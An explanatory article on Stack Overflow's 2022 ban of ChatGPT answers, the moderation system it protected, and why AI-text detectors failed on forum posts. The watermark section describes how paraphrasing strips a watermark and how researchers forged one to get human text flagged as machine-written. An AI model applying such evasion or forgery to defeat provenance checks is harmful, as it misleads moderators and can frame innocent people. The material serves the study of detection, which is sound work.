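# AI-written answers on question-and-answer sites: bans, detection and disputes over quality, 2022 to 2026

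## How question-and-answer sites controlled quality before chatbots

Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. It opened in 2008 and is the largest of about 170 question-and-answer sites in the Stack Exchange network, which is owned by Stack Exchange, Inc. (also known as Stack Overflow, Inc.). The other sites cover subjects such as mathematics, English usage and the Ubuntu operating system. Volunteers write the content and do nearly all of the checking. In 2019, more than 125,000 people a month were writing answers on the network for over 100 million monthly visitors, according to *The next CEO of Stack Overflow*, a post on the company co-founder's blog, Joel on Software.

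In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes a fluent answer to almost any question in seconds. Users were soon pasting its answers into Stack Overflow, and on 5 December the site's moderators banned such answers. People have argued ever since about whether anyone can reliably tell machine-written answers from human ones, and about who gets to decide what happens to the machine-written ones. In mid-2023 many volunteer moderators across Stack Overflow's network went on strike over the dispute. Much of it makes sense only in light of the quality-control system they were trying to protect.

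### From question to accepted answer

Suppose a beginner in the Python programming language writes a loop that goes through a list of numbers and removes the negative ones. It mostly works, but when two negative numbers are next to each other, the second one stays in the list. The beginner posts the code and asks why.

A new account starts with one point of reputation, the score that governs almost everything a user can do. The company defines it, in Stack Overflow's *What is reputation?*, as a rough measure of how far the community trusts someone. Because the asker is new, the question goes into a review queue, a list of posts waiting for an experienced user to look at them. Someone may tidy the formatting. Someone else may notice that another user asked the same thing years ago, and vote to close the question as a duplicate, which stops new answers but leaves the question readable. (For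 this particular question that is the likely outcome.)

Suppose the question stays open and gets two answers. The first explains that removing an item shifts every later item one place to the left, so the loop skips a number when it moves to the next place. It suggests building a new list of the numbers to keep. The second answer is just as well written but wrong. It advises going through the list by position and deleting by position, but the loop still runs to the list's original length after a deletion, so the program usually crashes. It works when the only negative number is last, so a reader who happens to test that case will think the answer is fine.

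Readers then vote on the answers. An upvote gives the answer's author 10 points, and a downvote takes 2 points from the author and 1 from the voter. The asker can mark one answer as accepted, which gives its author 15 points. A user can earn at most 200 points a day from votes. Answers with more votes normally appear higher on the page, and later visitors rely on that order. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) interviewed fourteen current and former users, moderators and employees of the network for *AI Didn't Start the Fire*. One said of the ranking that "it's always the top one or two that answer your question."

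An upvote adds five times as many points as a downvote removes, so an answer upvoted by one careless reader and downvoted by one careful reader still earns its author eight points. The author usually loses those points if the answer is deleted.

Users also gain powers as they earn reputation. Stack Overflow's *A Theory of Moderation* (2009) sets out most of the levels below; newer and smaller sites have lower thresholds.

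| Reputation | What the user may then do |
|---|---|
| 15 | Vote posts up; flag a post for attention |
| 125 | Vote posts down |
| 500 | Review posts by new users |
| 2,000 | Edit any question or answer without approval |
| 3,000 | Vote to close or reopen questions |
| 10,000 | Vote to delete questions |
| 20,000 | Vote to delete answers with a negative score |

A wrong answer should sink as people try it and vote it down, and once its score is below zero, a few high-reputation users can delete it. This is a quality-based system because people judge the post by its content alone at almost every step. An origin-based rule instead removes a post because of how the author produced it, even if the post is correct.

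### Who holds which power

Most quality control is done by curators, experienced users who edit, flag, close and vote without holding any office. The Mathematics site's yearly report, *2022 a year in moderation* (2023), lists 29,915 questions closed by the community and 1,743 by moderators, and 79,465 posts deleted by the community and 875 by moderators. The community's figures include actions that the software takes automatically. Moderators made most of the suspensions, 256 that year, and the other 106 were automatic, for cases such as a suspended user opening the account again.

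Moderators are volunteers, and on established sites the users elect them. According to Stack Exchange's *Who are the site moderators, and what is their role here?*, they serve for life unless they resign or, rarely, the company removes them. One moderator's vote is enough to close or delete a post, and moderators can see private data about accounts. The company calls them "human exception handlers", after the piece of a program that deals with rare errors, and its ideal moderator does as little as possible. In practice, many give over ten hours a week, according to Stack Overflow's *Our Theory of Moderation, Re-visited* (2018), which put the number of moderators across the network at more than 600.

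Community managers are paid employees who hold moderator powers on every site, help to run elections, settle disputes and carry messages between the volunteers and the rest of the company. Rosie, a director in the community department, describes the job in *Behind the scenes* (2025) as helping communities to manage themselves. The executives above the community managers control the software and the budget and make the final decisions on policy for the whole network.

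Each Stack Exchange site has a companion site called Meta, where users discuss and settle its rules. Wu and colleagues mention that the Interpersonal Skills site is strict about comments and that Science Fiction & Fantasy has a policy against flooding the front page. According to Stack Exchange's *Moderator Agreement policies*, communities define the vast majority of rules. The company keeps a small set that applies everywhere, and says it will show any new policy to a council of moderators, then to all moderators, before publishing it.

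The company, however, owns the sites. When a user of the Mathematics site brought up democracy in a discussion of the 2022 figures, the moderator Xander Henderson replied that a profit-making company runs the site and is "not beholden to any of us." Moderators must accept an agreement with the company. In the version that Stack Exchange (2020) announced, they agree to follow all official policies and to accept "additional guidance" from community staff and senior leadership. In return, the company promised them freedom to criticise its policies in public, a written reason for any removal, and an appeal, but it kept the right to remove a moderator outside the normal procedure. One user replying to the announcement wanted the word "public" inserted before "policies" and "guidance" so that the company could not bind moderators by private instruction, but the company did not change the wording.

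Shortly before October 2019, the company behind Stack Overflow dismissed Monica Cellio, a moderator on six of its sites, without warning during a dispute about pronouns in a new code of conduct. David Fullerton, then the chief technology officer, apologised on Meta for having skipped "several critical parts of the process" and promised that users would be "involved in the process, not just informed after decisions have been made". Readers voted the apology down to a score of −676. In *The moderators of Blender Stack Exchange are on strike*, all the moderators of the site for Blender, a 3D-graphics program, declared themselves inactive except in critical cases. Dice (2019) reported that Stack Overflow itself went from 22 moderators to 19. Cellio later settled with the company, which invited Cellio to apply for reinstatement. Cellio did not apply because of concerns about the new process, as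 explained in *Defend Monica from Defamation by Stack Overflow*.

In January 2020, Stack Overflow fired two long-serving members of its community staff, according to the timeline in Harvard D3's *Stack Overflow*. A month later, the company acknowledged in *Sharing our first quarter 2020 community roadmap* (2020) that users "don't feel heard".

A former moderator told Wu and colleagues that there would probably have been no strike if the AI problem had come up in 2015. The researchers agree, and see AI as the trigger and lost trust as the deeper cause. They interviewed 14 of the 195 people they contacted, in 2024 and 2025, so hindsight and self-selection may have affected the findings. Hindsight could not have affected the company's own admission, which came almost three years before ChatGPT.

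### The effort of writing and the effort of checking

The system assumes that writing a plausible answer takes about as much effort as checking one, though the company never quite spells this out in its documents. The company's stated plan was to spread the work of moderation over "thousands of teeny-tiny slices of effort" by ordinary users, which works only as long as those users together contribute enough effort.

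Stack Overflow received more answers than its moderators and reviewers could check properly. Stack Overflow (2013) reported that by March 2013 the site was getting more than 7,000 questions and 11,000 answers a day. If a proper check takes ten minutes (reading the answer, running the code, trying an awkward case), checking every answer would take roughly 1,800 hours a day. Twenty-two moderators working ten hours each supply 220 hours a week. The review queues could not close the gap, since in thirty days of early 2013 reviewers handled roughly 10,000 posts suspected of low quality, about one in fifty of all posts that arrived.

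Nobody ever checked everything on the site, but it managed for two reasons. First, users did much of the checking themselves, because people who needed an answer tried it and voted on the result. Second, bad answers were usually easy to recognize. Somebody who did not understand Python lists would usually write something short, muddled or off the point, and a curator could spot that in seconds. Writing a wrong answer that looked expert took time and some knowledge, and people with both usually preferred to do other things.

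A language model removes that second protection. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Its answers can sound expert without being correct. The first version of ChatGPT did not run the code it proposed, so it could present a broken loop in the same clear, confident prose as a working one.

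A person who needs twenty minutes to write an answer can post three in an hour, while someone who pastes in a chatbot's text can post one a minute. If each answer still takes ten minutes to check, that one poster creates full-time work for ten checkers. The reputation system adds a motive, since every upvote earns the same 10 points however little work went into the answer. Even if the chatbot is right most of the time, the answers still need checking, because a reader cannot otherwise tell which ones are wrong.

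### Three error rates

Checking content is slow, so it is tempting to use software to judge where a text came from instead. An AI-text detector scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a given text. Its usefulness depends on three numbers.

The base rate is the share of tested posts that are AI-written. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector labels as AI. The false discovery rate is the share of texts labelled as AI that people wrote. The last two have similar names, but their values can be very different.

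Take 1,000 answers, of which a chatbot wrote 100, so that the base rate is 10 percent. A detector catches 80 of those 100, and its false positive rate is 5 percent, which means that it also flags 45 of the 900 human answers. It has flagged 125 answers in all, and 45 of them, or 36 percent, are the work of people. Now let the base rate be 2 percent. The same detector catches 16 of 20 AI answers and flags 49 of 980 human ones, and the false discovery rate is 75 percent. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *f* the false positive rate and *t* the share of AI texts that the detector catches,

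false discovery rate = *f*(1 − *b*) / (*f*(1 − *b*) + *t* × *b*).

Users who write more answers are also more likely to be falsely flagged at least once. If each honest answer has a 5 percent chance of a false flag, someone who has written twenty has a 64 percent chance of at least one, assuming the errors are independent. They probably are not, because the answers share one person's writing style.

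A detector's maker can measure its false positive rate in advance by testing it on texts known to be human-written. A moderator deciding whether to suspend someone needs the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged posts that people wrote. That rate depends on what share of the site's posts are AI-written, which nobody can count on a live site without being able to tell AI-written posts from human ones.

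## December 2022 to April 2023: the flood of ChatGPT answers and the first bans

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and anyone could use it for free. Within days people had pasted thousands of its answers into Stack Overflow. One user remarked that some accounts that had posted only a few answers in several years were now posting more than fifty in less than a day. On 5 December the site's moderators announced a ban on ChatGPT answers.

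The moderators called the ban temporary because only those online that weekend had taken part in the decision. They later explained on Stack Overflow that they felt they had no right to impose a permanent rule on everyone, but felt responsible for keeping the site working while its users and the company decided what to do. They consulted the company before posting the announcement. Its score rose above 5,400, which the moderators read as overwhelming agreement, and they eventually dropped the word "temporary". The ban was still in force in July 2026, when Stack Overflow's *Policy* applied it to all generative AI, which here means any tool that composes text in reply to a prompt.

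### The moderators' reasoning

In their short original announcement, which ByteNote's *Stack Overflow 将暂时封禁使用 ChatGPT 生成回答的用户* reprinted in full for Chinese readers, Stack Overflow's moderators started from the premise that ChatGPT got too few answers right, but they gave no figure. OpenAI had warned, as ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* reported, that the chatbot sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". The company said this was hard to fix because its training process had no source of truth to check answers against, and because a more cautious chatbot would refuse questions it could answer.

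The moderators saw a need for a new rule mainly because ChatGPT's answers took less effort to write than to check, rather than because so many were wrong. The wrong answers looked like good ones, and only a detailed reading by an expert could expose them. Many of the people posting them could not check them or did not bother. The moderators wrote that the posts, which were arriving in the thousands, had "effectively swamped" the volunteers who check quality.

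Moderators concluded that they had to act against "users, rather than individual posts". For example, if an account posts fifty answers in a day and half of them contain an error, checking them all at ten minutes each takes more than eight hours. A moderator who checks only five spends fifty minutes and has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one bad answer, if the errors are independent. The moderator can then stop the account and delete the rest unread, which saves more than seven hours but also deletes some correct answers.

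### What the ban covered, and the penalties

The moderators said they would sanction anyone they believed had used ChatGPT, "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable", so the ban depended on a post's origin, whatever its quality. The later text also forbids using an AI tool to reword an answer, so programmers who work out a solution themselves and ask a chatbot to tidy their English also break the rule. The ban covers everything a user posts except the "About me" text on a profile.

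Questions about code written by ChatGPT were a less clear case. Makyen, who had posted the ban, wanted stricter limits on them too, because a request to fix one broken piece of chatbot code is of little use to later readers.

ITPro noted at the time that the announcement did not specify the sanctions. Stack Exchange confirmed in June 2023 that it had explicitly allowed suspensions for a single offence. These apparently lasted 30 days, since one user replied to the announcement asking for a penalty "much, much harsher than 30 days". Another user mentioned seven days as a common suspension and said that ordinary bad answers did not usually lead even to that. Under the milder policy on Stack Overflow's later help page, *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*, moderators will probably delete the post and may warn the author, and repeat offenders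 may be suspended.

By 8 December the company had also raised the wait between answers from three minutes to thirty for users with fewer than 125 points. A newcomer who gets one upvote per answer needs thirteen answers to reach 125 points, so the minimum time to get there rose from 36 minutes to six hours.

On the day of the ban, a user had proposed a much stricter limit of one answer an hour for low-reputation users, or perhaps two a day. The user argued that nobody can read a question, reproduce the problem, test a solution and write it up every three minutes. Others objected that a time limit does not make anyone check an answer, and that a patient user could still paste in ten bad ones a day. It would also hold up an expert who had one free hour and several easy questions to answer. Unlike the ban, though, a time limit can be enforced without working out whether AI wrote an answer.

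### How often ChatGPT was wrong in 2023

The moderators had relied on what they saw on the site. Better evidence came eight months later. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 real Stack Overflow questions. The researchers chose questions on popular, average and obscure topics, from before and after the chatbot's release, that asked for an explanation of a concept, instructions for a task, or help finding a bug. They gave each question to the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, in a new session.

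Two of the researchers then labelled the answers sentence by sentence, comparing them with the accepted human answers and official documentation. They practised on small batches until they agreed closely, and divided up the rest. An answer counted as correct only if it contained no false statement, no misunderstanding of the question, no faulty code and no misused term.

By that standard, 52 percent of the answers were incorrect. The share was 45 percent for the most-viewed questions and 58 percent for the least-viewed, probably because the training data contained more material on popular topics. Of the errors in code, 48 percent were errors of logic, and 39 percent came from misusing a library or function or inventing one. Only 2 percent were syntax errors, which a programmer's tools catch at once. One program kept lowering a variable inside a loop until it divided by zero. Readers would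 rarely notice such errors at a glance, which supports the moderators' point that incorrect answers can look correct.

The labelling took about 216 person-hours, or 25 minutes per answer. That includes practice rounds, and a curator would not label every sentence, but it suggests that ten minutes is a low estimate for a proper check.

Kabir and colleagues also watched twelve programmers, eleven of them students, compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The participants could search the web and run the code, though they could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. They had twenty minutes in all, a little over four minutes for each pair of answers. They failed to recognise incorrect answers 39 percent of the time. When asked why, seven of them mentioned ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations. In 35 percent of the pairs they preferred the chatbot's answer, and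 77 percent of the chatbot answers they preferred were wrong. (ChatGPT had got five of the eight questions in this part wrong, so somebody choosing with no regard to correctness would have scored about 63 percent. With so few choices the difference means little.)

The participants correctly identified the ChatGPT answer about 81 percent of the time. They saw two answers side by side and knew that exactly one was the chatbot's, so random guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. A moderator looking at a single post has a harder task.

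In the 52 percent figure, an answer with one misused term counts as incorrect even if its code solves the asker's problem. Kabir and colleagues did not label ordinary human answers in the same way, so the figure does not show whether ChatGPT's answers were worse than typical Stack Overflow answers, as opposed to accepted ones. Their twelve programmers did rate the human answers as more correct, at 4.41 out of 5 against 3.21 for ChatGPT's. *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?* (2023) likewise rated ChatGPT's answers below human ones on every aspect considered.

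These findings are dated, because models have improved greatly since. Kabir and colleagues also used only the chatbot's first reply to each question and asked no follow-ups. Even then, paying users had access to a better model, GPT-4. When they gave it a sample of 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, it answered six correctly. If GPT-4 also got right every question that GPT-3.5 had, its error rate would be around 37 percent, though 21 questions is a small sample for such an estimate.

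### What other communities decided

The company let each site in its network decide, but it insisted that AI-written text is not the poster's own work, so posters had to credit the tool even on sites that allowed it. According to *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026), eighteen of the nearly 180 sites had a ban by April 2023. Users of the role-playing games site voted overwhelmingly for a ban in February, after removing several AI-written posts. Ask Ubuntu and Academia also had bans.

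Worldbuilding Stack Exchange, a site for people who invent fictional worlds, banned AI text completely but set gentler penalties than Stack Overflow. Its moderators delete AI text whether or not the poster admits to using it. They send the poster a message for a small first offence and suspend them for seven days for a repeated or larger one.

Outside the network, communities disagreed mostly about how to treat people who disclosed using AI. Home Assistant, a project that makes free software for controlling household devices, banned AI answers on 23 January 2023. Under *Want to help others?* (2023), people who paste in an AI answer and hide its source lose access to the community. Those who name the source get a warning, and moderators delete the post. Suggesting that the asker try ChatGPT also breaks the rule. The project's reason was that the errors were often so subtle that only an expert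 could find them, and an expert would not need the chatbot. Wrong answers also harm beginners, who try them, fail, and assume the mistake is their own.

The forum for the Python programming language came close to banning AI-written answers but did not do so. In the discussion *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, several regulars wanted to follow Stack Overflow, while another counted fewer than a dozen participants and thought it too early to speak of a consensus. One member drafted a rule that only asked posters to disclose any AI tool they had used, as they should credit a blog or a manual. Others urged that member to wait, partly because some people opposed any use of these tools. The forum's staff later permanently banned the account whose post had started the discussion, because it was promoting a website by copying other people's old Stack Overflow questions and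 adding a link.

On the site of Drupal, a free system for building websites, moderators argued over whether they needed a rule on AI-generated posts. A contributor called catch thought they didn't, because the posts were worthless and moderators could ban the posters as spammers. The moderator gisle disagreed in *Do we need a policy on AI-generated content*, arguing that deleting posts is a form of censorship and that moderators should do it only under a clear published rule. Drupal's rules defined spam as advertising, but many of the AI posts advertised nothing, and the people posting them seemed to want credit for contributing.

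Drupal's staff then added a rule that allows contributors to use AI if they disclose it, review and test its output, and correct its mistakes. Anyone who posts irrelevant or broken AI material in bulk can expect a ban. The user catch worried that the rule would let through long, useless comments as long as they carried a disclaimer. Drupal later made an exception for its support forums, where it told people not to answer questions with AI.

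### Judging the answer or judging where it came from

Many users thought Stack Overflow should keep judging the answers themselves, as it always had. In *Timeline for Ban ChatGPT network-wide* (2022), a record of the comments on a proposal to extend the ban to every site, a user called Braiam wrote that an answer either satisfies the person who asked or it doesn't. The site already had votes for deciding that. On Drupal, a contributor posted a comment urging people to judge a text by its quality and not by how it was made, then revealed that AI had written most of the comment from a one-line note.

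The other side replied that voting was not working. Readers upvoted answers that looked good, and according to one regular, chatbot posts rarely got the downvotes they deserved. The experiment by Kabir and colleagues is consistent with this, since people with time to run the code still missed many of the errors. People also vote on one post at a time, so voting falls behind when somebody posts dozens.

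If the problem was bad answers in bulk, moderators could have suspended people for posting them, whoever wrote the answers, as several users argued. One asked why a misleading answer should be treated differently because its author was "a fleshy being instead of a silicon one". A reply compared ChatGPT to a self-driving car: after a crash, the authorities take one human driver off the road, but they would have to remove every car running the same software. The comparison is weak, because ChatGPT got many answers right and one wrong answer is little evidence that the next will be wrong.

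Another user had a better reply, that people who write bad answers themselves may learn, while people who paste them can only continue or stop. Stack Overflow has always tolerated beginners who answer badly in good faith, and gisle took the same position on Drupal. Suspending people after a few wrong answers would have caught those beginners along with the people pasting from a chatbot. The rule based on an answer's origin let moderators be severe with people who pasted and patient with beginners, provided they could tell them apart.

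Some users opposed ChatGPT answers even when they were correct, because anyone who wants one can ask ChatGPT, and people come to Stack Overflow for something else. This argument is persuasive for unchecked text, but less so when an expert corrects the chatbot's draft before posting it, because the asker could not have done that alone. A few people therefore suggested labelling AI answers, or having the site post them from an official account for humans to correct. Critics of both ideas said the few people who review posts would spend their time checking a machine's output. One user feared the site becoming "a factory for human fact-checking of AI model outputs". Others pointed out that developers train language models on Stack Overflow's pages, so the chatbots would end up learning from their own mistakes.

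These reasons age differently. The moderators' argument of December 2022 depends on how often ChatGPT was wrong, and a better chatbot weakens it. Home Assistant accepted this and promised to reconsider its rule if AI systems improved. Stack Overflow's later help page relies more on reasons that would survive a better chatbot. Askers expect an answer that a human has written and vetted, they may already have tried a chatbot, and the tools cannot cite their sources to the site's standard. (The last of these could change too, but it does not turn on whether the answer is right.)

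Any rule based on an answer's origin requires someone to establish that origin, and users saw the difficulty on the first day. One of the highest-scoring replies to the ban asked how anyone could know that an answer came from ChatGPT, and whether to report a correct answer on a hunch. One defence of the rule was that it would deter many people even if moderators could seldom prove a case. That is probably true, but it doesn't help people whom moderators wrongly suspect.

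A member of the Python forum admitted to having just accused someone on Stack Overflow of posting AI text, then realising that the text was obviously human. An OpenAI employee on the same forum supported a ban on AI content but asked people to be careful with accusations. People had been sending the employee strange-looking code for a couple of months, and the employee thought most of it had not come from ChatGPT, since beginners had always written bizarre code.

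Makyen advised Stack Overflow users to flag suspect posts for a moderator and say nothing to the author. By February 2023 there were tens of thousands of these posts, too many for anyone to question each author and wait for a reply. Moderators could also see an account's full history and might find a pattern that a single answer did not show.

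## Early 2023: how AI-text detectors work and why they failed on forum posts

Moderators could look through an account's whole history, but most other users saw only the answer in front of them. Many pasted it into a free online detector to check their suspicion before flagging it, as the moderator Journeyman Geek recalled in a reply to Stack Exchange (2023). Many detectors were available, and *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text* compared fourteen in 2023.

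A detector labels a text as AI-written if the text's score, usually from 0 to 1, passes a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but lets more AI-written text through. The tools of early 2023 were poor, and better ones have since replaced them. The company relied on the early tools' error rates in May 2023 when it told moderators to stop suspending people for posting AI text.

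### Classifiers trained on examples

Many detectors are classifiers trained on large numbers of texts by people and by language models, each labeled with its source. Developers start from an existing language model that already turns text into lists of numbers, and add a final step that turns those numbers into a single score. During training, the program scores a text, compares the score with the label, and adjusts its internal settings slightly to bring the two closer. After many thousands of rounds, it gives high scores to text that resembles the machine-written examples. Developers don't specify which features it should use, so it is hard to find out why it flagged a particular text.

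OpenAI built such a classifier in 2019 for GPT-2, an ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT. According to *GPT-Sentinel* (2023), OpenAI trained it on 200,000 labelled texts, and it recognised GPT-2's output with about 90 percent accuracy. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, put it online, and its *RoBERTa Base OpenAI Detector* page describes it as a detector of GPT-2's output. According to *Writing like a robot*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, it was also fairly good at spotting text from other models, which may be why people kept using it after ChatGPT came out.

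On 31 January 2023 OpenAI released a new classifier for the public to try. OpenAI had trained it on pairs of texts about the same topic, one by a person and one by a language model, so that the classifier could not just learn which topics people write about. On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, it caught 26 percent of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the human ones, according to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023).

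Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models* reports 0.97 for the new classifier on OpenAI's ordinary validation texts and 0.66 on the difficult set. The older published classifier scored 0.95 on the ordinary texts and 0.43, worse than random guessing, on the difficult ones.

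Those gaps are typical of trained classifiers, which do well on text like their training examples and can fail badly on anything else. OpenAI warned that its classifier was sometimes extremely confident and wrong on unfamiliar text. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) explains that ChatGPT tends to write more than a person would in reply to the same prompt, and that a classifier learns to treat length as a sign of AI unless its developers correct for this. Such a classifier is more likely to flag long answers, which on a question-and-answer site often come from the most conscientious people.

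OpenAI withdrew its classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

### Tests of how predictable the words are

Another family of detectors needs no labelled examples. Language models mostly generate likely next words (or pieces of words, called tokens), so a detector can run a language model over a finished text and look up how likely each word was. If the words were likely throughout, a model may have generated them.

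The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of *n* words to which the model gives the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*).

Suppose a language model gives the four words of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. These multiply to 1/64, and the phrase's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. The phrase is as predictable as if the model were choosing among fewer than three equally likely words at each step. If the writer had chosen two unusual words, making the probabilities 0.5, 0.01, 0.25 and 0.02, the perplexity would be about 14. On average, people make more of these unusual choices than chatbots do.

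Stanford researchers refined the idea with DetectGPT, a program that rewrites small parts of a passage many times and compares the probability of each version with that of the original. Almost any change to a language model's own wording tends to make it less probable, while changes to a person's wording can raise or lower the probability. Stanford HAI's *Human Writer or AI?* (2023) reported an accuracy of up to 95 percent.

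Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that these methods work best with the same model that wrote the text. OpenAI did not release the model behind ChatGPT, so detector makers had to calculate the probabilities with a different one. Most of the seven detectors tested in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) relied on GPT-2. When Epoch AI compared detectors in 2026, GPTZero still relied on perplexity, while Pangram used a trained classifier instead.

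### Watermarks

Developers can make AI text much easier to detect by having the model mark it during writing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a way to do this in January 2023. Before each word, a secret random-number generator uses the previous word to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the model slightly favors green words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone who has the generator can rebuild the lists and count the green words to detect the mark.

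If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a person writing 200 words will use about 100 green ones by chance, with a standard deviation of about seven. A text with 140 is almost six standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts. Sadasivan and colleagues cite a test on news articles in which the scheme caught 99.8 percent of AI texts with a false positive rate of 1 percent.

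Moderators could not use watermarks, because a watermark works only if the model's maker adds one. When OpenAI withdrew its classifier, it was still researching ways to mark the origin of text. Even if it had watermarked ChatGPT, a user could have switched to a model without a watermark.

A user could also have paraphrased the text. Sadasivan and colleagues took watermarked passages of about 300 tokens and had a second AI program reword them five times in a row. The detection rate fell from 99.3 percent to 9.7 percent, and human raters judged 89 percent of the paraphrases to be high in grammar or text quality. The researchers also forged the watermark by querying a watermarked model a million times to estimate the green lists for 181 common English words. A person then used these lists to write text that the detector classified as machine-written.

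A company can also store everything its chatbot writes and search that store for a match, but then it has to keep its users' conversations. The same researchers found that someone could frame an innocent person by asking the chatbot to paraphrase that person's essay, which puts a close match into the store.

### Why forum posts are hard to classify

All of these methods add up many weak clues, so they need enough text to work. OpenAI called its classifier "very unreliable" below 1,000 characters, or roughly 150 to 250 words. Many answers on Stack Overflow are shorter than that and are partly code. When the company that runs Stack Overflow tested detectors on its sites, it included answers of only 400 characters, or about 70 words.

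Code is even harder to classify, because a programming language's rules and conventions determine much of what comes next. To remove the negative numbers from a Python list, for example, an expert and a chatbot would probably both write `[n for n in numbers if n >= 0]`. Apart from the variable names, there is almost nothing in that line to choose, so it gives almost no evidence of who wrote it. A watermark would also give little evidence, since a model cannot favour green words where only one word will run. OpenAI described its classifier as unreliable on code, and gave the extreme case of a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it.

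The prose around the code is formulaic too. Good answers name the function, say what it does, quote the error message and point to the documentation. A perplexity test will find this kind of writing predictable, partly because it is standard and partly because language models trained on Stack Overflow's own pages. Long-standing contributors may therefore look more like a machine than the average person does, simply because the machine learned from people like them. (Nobody seems to have measured how large that effect is.)

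Sadasivan and colleagues mention evidence that some trained classifiers adapt well to new language models but fail on unfamiliar kinds of human writing. For moderators, this is worse than failing on new models, because it leads to false accusations.

### The theoretical limit and the reply to it

Better engineering could fix some of these faults, but in March 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues argued that part of the problem would remain even for a perfect detector. Their result depends on how much AI text and human text differ overall, measured by the total variation distance (TV). TV is the largest possible difference between the share of AI output that falls into a given collection of texts and the share of human writing that does. If the widest gap comes from a collection that contains 60 percent of all AI output and 40 percent of all human writing, TV is 0.2. It is 0 if the two sources are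 identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

A detector with a fixed threshold picks out one such collection, the texts it flags. So the share of AI texts it catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If *t* is the share caught and *f* the false positive rate, then *t* ≤ *f* + TV, and of course *t* cannot be more than 1. Plotting the highest possible *t* for every *f* from 0 to 1 and taking the area underneath gives

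AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and AI text is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At that distance, a detector that wrongly flags 2 percent of human texts could catch at most 22 percent of AI texts. Catching 90 percent with a false positive rate of 1 percent would require a TV of at least 0.89.

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't determine how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as language models improve. They support this with experiments on small artificial languages and with estimates showing that larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to the web text they were trained on. But GPT-2 was trained only to imitate text. Developers train chatbots further to give answers that people rate highly, and nothing in that process pushes their style towards the way people normally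 write.

In the study by Kabir and colleagues, twelve programmers picked out ChatGPT's answer from a pair 81 percent of the time. AUROC measures exactly this kind of choice between one AI text and one human text, so their AUROC was about 0.81. By the inequality, TV must have been at least 0.38 for those questions. This is only a rough check, because the sample was small and the programmers were comparing ChatGPT's answers with accepted ones. Still, it suggests that in 2023 the two kinds of text differed a good deal and that the detectors could have done better.

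Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the inequality and replied a month later that it covers only a single sample. Somebody trying to decide whether an account is a bot can read many of its posts. Small differences add up over several samples from the same source, and the distance between the two sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number grows. With TV at 0.1, one sample allows an AUROC of at most about 0.6, but enough samples bring it as near to 1 as anyone likes, unless AI and human text are exactly alike. If TV is δ, the number needed to reach an AUROC of ε grows in proportion to

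(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε)).

Halving the distance between AI and human writing therefore means collecting about four times as much text.

Chakraborty and colleagues then tried this on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. A simple classifier based only on which words occurred had an AUROC of 0.73 with one passage and 0.97 with two. Ready-made detectors improved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 as the texts got longer. Paraphrasing lowered their performance by around 15 percent, but they still improved with length. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* takes the theory to mean that about 500 words should be enough for detection even when TV is very small.

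Few forum answers run to 500 words, but an account may have dozens of answers, so the reply gives some support to the moderators' decision to judge users rather than single posts. However, it assumes that one source wrote everything, and a real user may paste one answer and write the next. Chakraborty and colleagues also show that detection requires more text when the samples resemble each other, as one person's answers do. Most importantly, the guarantee applies only to the best possible detector. A real detector that mistakes someone's style for a machine's will probably make the same mistake on that person's next answer, and checking twenty answers may only make the mistake look more certain. Stack Exchange warned moderators that one false positive made others on the same user's answers more likely.

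### The company's tests on old posts

The company had a huge stock of forum posts from before ChatGPT's release, which most detector makers lacked. It could treat all of these posts as human-written, so any that a detector flagged were false positives.

In the company's first survey, reported to moderators on 29 May 2023, the detectors misclassified 32 percent of such posts, with a margin of error of 6 points. Requiring more than one detector to agree reduced this to 12 percent, with a margin of 7 points. Philippe, the head of the company's community team, named the two tools as ZeroGPT and a detector from Hugging Face in the June 2023 post *GPT on the platform*. The Hugging Face detector was probably the old GPT-2 classifier, although the post does not identify the model. The margins of error imply a sample of only about a hundred posts.

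The company then ran Hugging Face's detector on 500 random answers from before ChatGPT, each at least 400 characters long. The threshold made a great difference:

| Score needed to label a post as AI | Human answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | about 1 in 5.5 (18%) |
| 0.90 | about 1 in 13 (8%) |
| 0.97 | about 1 in 20 (5%) |
| 0.9975 | about 1 in 50 (2%) |

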